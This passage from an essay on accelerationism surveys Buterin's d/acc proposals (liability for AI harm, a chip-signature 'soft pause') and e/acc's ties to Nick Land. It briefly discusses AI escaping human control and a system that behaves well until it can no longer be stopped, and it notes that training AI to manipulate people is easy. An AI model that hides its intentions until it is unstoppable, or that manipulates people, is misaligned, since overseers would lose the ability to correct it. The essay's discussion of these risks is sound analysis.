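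Another reader replied that it depends on how much an AI gains from extra computing power. If its abilities grow with the logarithm of its computing power, each tenfold increase adds only the same amount. In that case, an escaped superintelligence would be only a little stronger than the AIs still under human control, and people who held most of the world's computers and weapons could make up the difference. If abilities grow faster than that, the escaped system might be unstoppable. The reader thought the evidence on existing methods pointed to diminishing returns, but conceded that someone could find a better method.

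A third reader doubted that defence could keep up at all in some areas, such as manipulation. Training an AI to manipulate people is a fairly simple optimisation problem, because the trainer can measure whether the manipulation worked. It is much harder to define what protecting someone from manipulation would mean.

Buterin never answered the one-try objection in exactly that form, but in January 2025 he addressed a similar one, which he called the most compelling argument against his first essay. The argument is that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defences, so somebody has to slow the dangerous work down. He admitted that he had not proposed any specific way to do that, and now offered two measures.

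The first was legal liability for the harm an AI does. He preferred to place it on users, since they decide what the AI is for. But he accepted that many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so the companies that build or run the AI would have to share the liability. He also suggested holding people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security.

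The second measure, for use if liability proved too weak, was a "soft pause". Industrial AI chips would run only if they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. If the bodies withheld the signatures, the world would lose 90–99% of its available computing power for a year or two. The signatures would cover all the chips or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army.

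Buterin called both measures stopgaps to buy time for the defences, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. The pause also depends on a warning. He pictured the signatories acting once AI was "starting to do things that risk catastrophic damage". A system that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped would give no such warning, so the one-try objection still applies to it.

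*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives another reason for pessimism. If governments regulate AI only lightly and rely on defensive technology, the defences have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. The paper does say that the approach might prevent some disasters.

D/acc, meanwhile, became the subject of events and course readings. Buterin (2024) gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision*, at a one-day d/acc summit in November 2024 during Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, included his follow-up essay in its audio series of course readings. In July 2025 Buterin responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads to either utopia or annihilation by 2030. He objected that the scenario has the AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely improve. Kokotajlo (2025),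 who co-wrote the scenario, reposted the response with detailed comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

In May 2026 Andreessen's firm published an interview with Buterin, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026). It discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom, which is d/acc's programme under another name. The d/acc label was still in use that year, when Buterin debated Verdon.

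### From who steers to what to speed up

The main prefixes of the 2010s stood for different views about control of acceleration. L/acc writers wanted the left to direct it, r/acc writers sided with capital, and u/acc writers denied that anybody could direct it. Bl/acc and g/acc were exceptions, since they dealt with race and gender. The technology labels that came after 2022 stand for different views about what people should speed up, which is nearly everything for e/acc and whatever protects people for d/acc and def/acc. Supporters of these newer labels assume that the choice makes a difference, whereas u/acc writers thought it made none in the long run.

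E/acc is inconsistent about whether technocapitalism can be stopped. Its founders wrote that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", as Santiago Cortés noted, but they campaigned against people who might stop it. E/acc inherited this problem from r/acc, where Land had the same difficulty.

D/acc has more in common with l/acc than with r/acc or u/acc. Like Buterin, Srnicek and Williams thought that the profit motive leads people to develop the wrong things and that people can deliberately develop better ones. But they were willing to accept top-down authority and wanted to leave capitalism behind, while Buterin distrusts central planners and tells developers to "build profitable things".

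Buterin's interests also overlap with those of u/acc. Berger drew on James Scott's work on what planners cannot see, and recommended cryptography and life beyond the state's reach. Buterin cites Scott's book on the stateless uplands of Asia and has spent his career on cryptography. The overlap probably comes from shared reading. In his essay, Buterin credits e/acc and the effective altruists but mentions none of the older factions.

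### Land's machine and Andreessen's

The most direct link between the old accelerationism and the new is the term "techno-capital machine," which Andreessen credits to Nick Land in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He also lists Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Andreessen writes that the machine "serves us" and "may be the most pro-human thing there is."

Land believes nearly the reverse. In "Meltdown" (1994) he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". Palladium explains why Land thinks people are only capitalism's temporary host. People built markets and machines as means to their own ends. Competition rewards whoever reinvests more in those means, so over time building up capital becomes the end, and people become an input that loses value because machines get cheaper and better and people do not.

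The Palladium writer told Land that we should make sure the system keeps serving human purposes, and Land politely called him a "monkey socialist". Andreessen adopted Land's description of the machine but gave it a different outcome. He would not enforce human purposes on the machine, because he thinks it already serves them. He does not answer the argument about means and ends.

The older accelerationists complained that e/acc had kept only their name. In January 2023 Colquhoun, who writes as Xenogothic, defined accelerationism as a way to keep pressing for postcapitalist aims, and expected many readers to find this definition "wholly unrecognisable". That December Colquhoun recalled that the old blogs had been occupied with Mark Fisher's question of where to find a left that could speak for "an alien future" as confidently as Land did. Few e/acc supporters were looking for a left of any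 kind. *Cute/Acc’s Postmodern Princedoms* (2024), also by Colquhoun, quotes Alex Williams's early warning against embracing capital in the "hope that markets can deliver utopia", and adds "Take note, e/acc" in brackets.

Noys, who named accelerationism but never liked it, thinks e/acc inherited more than the name. In his view, e/acc borrows from Land and from science fiction, and is evidence of "the strength and persistence of right accelerationism". He argues that it takes the novelist William Gibson's nightmare of corporations as vast, possibly intelligent beings and presents it as something to look forward to.

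*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also treats e/acc as a form of accelerationism, which it defines as the belief that the only way out of capitalism's problems is through them. That definition fits Srnicek and Williams well but Andreessen badly, because he does not want a way out of capitalism.

Colquhoun and Noys are partly talking about different things. Colquhoun compares e/acc with the left-wing and unconditional blogs, and it took almost nothing from those. Noys compares it with Land and has a good case, though it rests more on the founders than on the investors. The founders, Jezos and Bayeslord, wrote that capitalism is a form of intelligence and that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. Land could have agreed with both statements, whereas the investors Andreessen and Tan promised abundance for people.

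Some accounts also report that Land supports e/acc. His support would be weak evidence that e/acc descends from his ideas, since he has reason to welcome anyone who speeds the process up, whatever their purpose. The founders were more inclined to distance themselves, and swarthy had already distinguished e/acc from right accelerationism in the founding newsletter.
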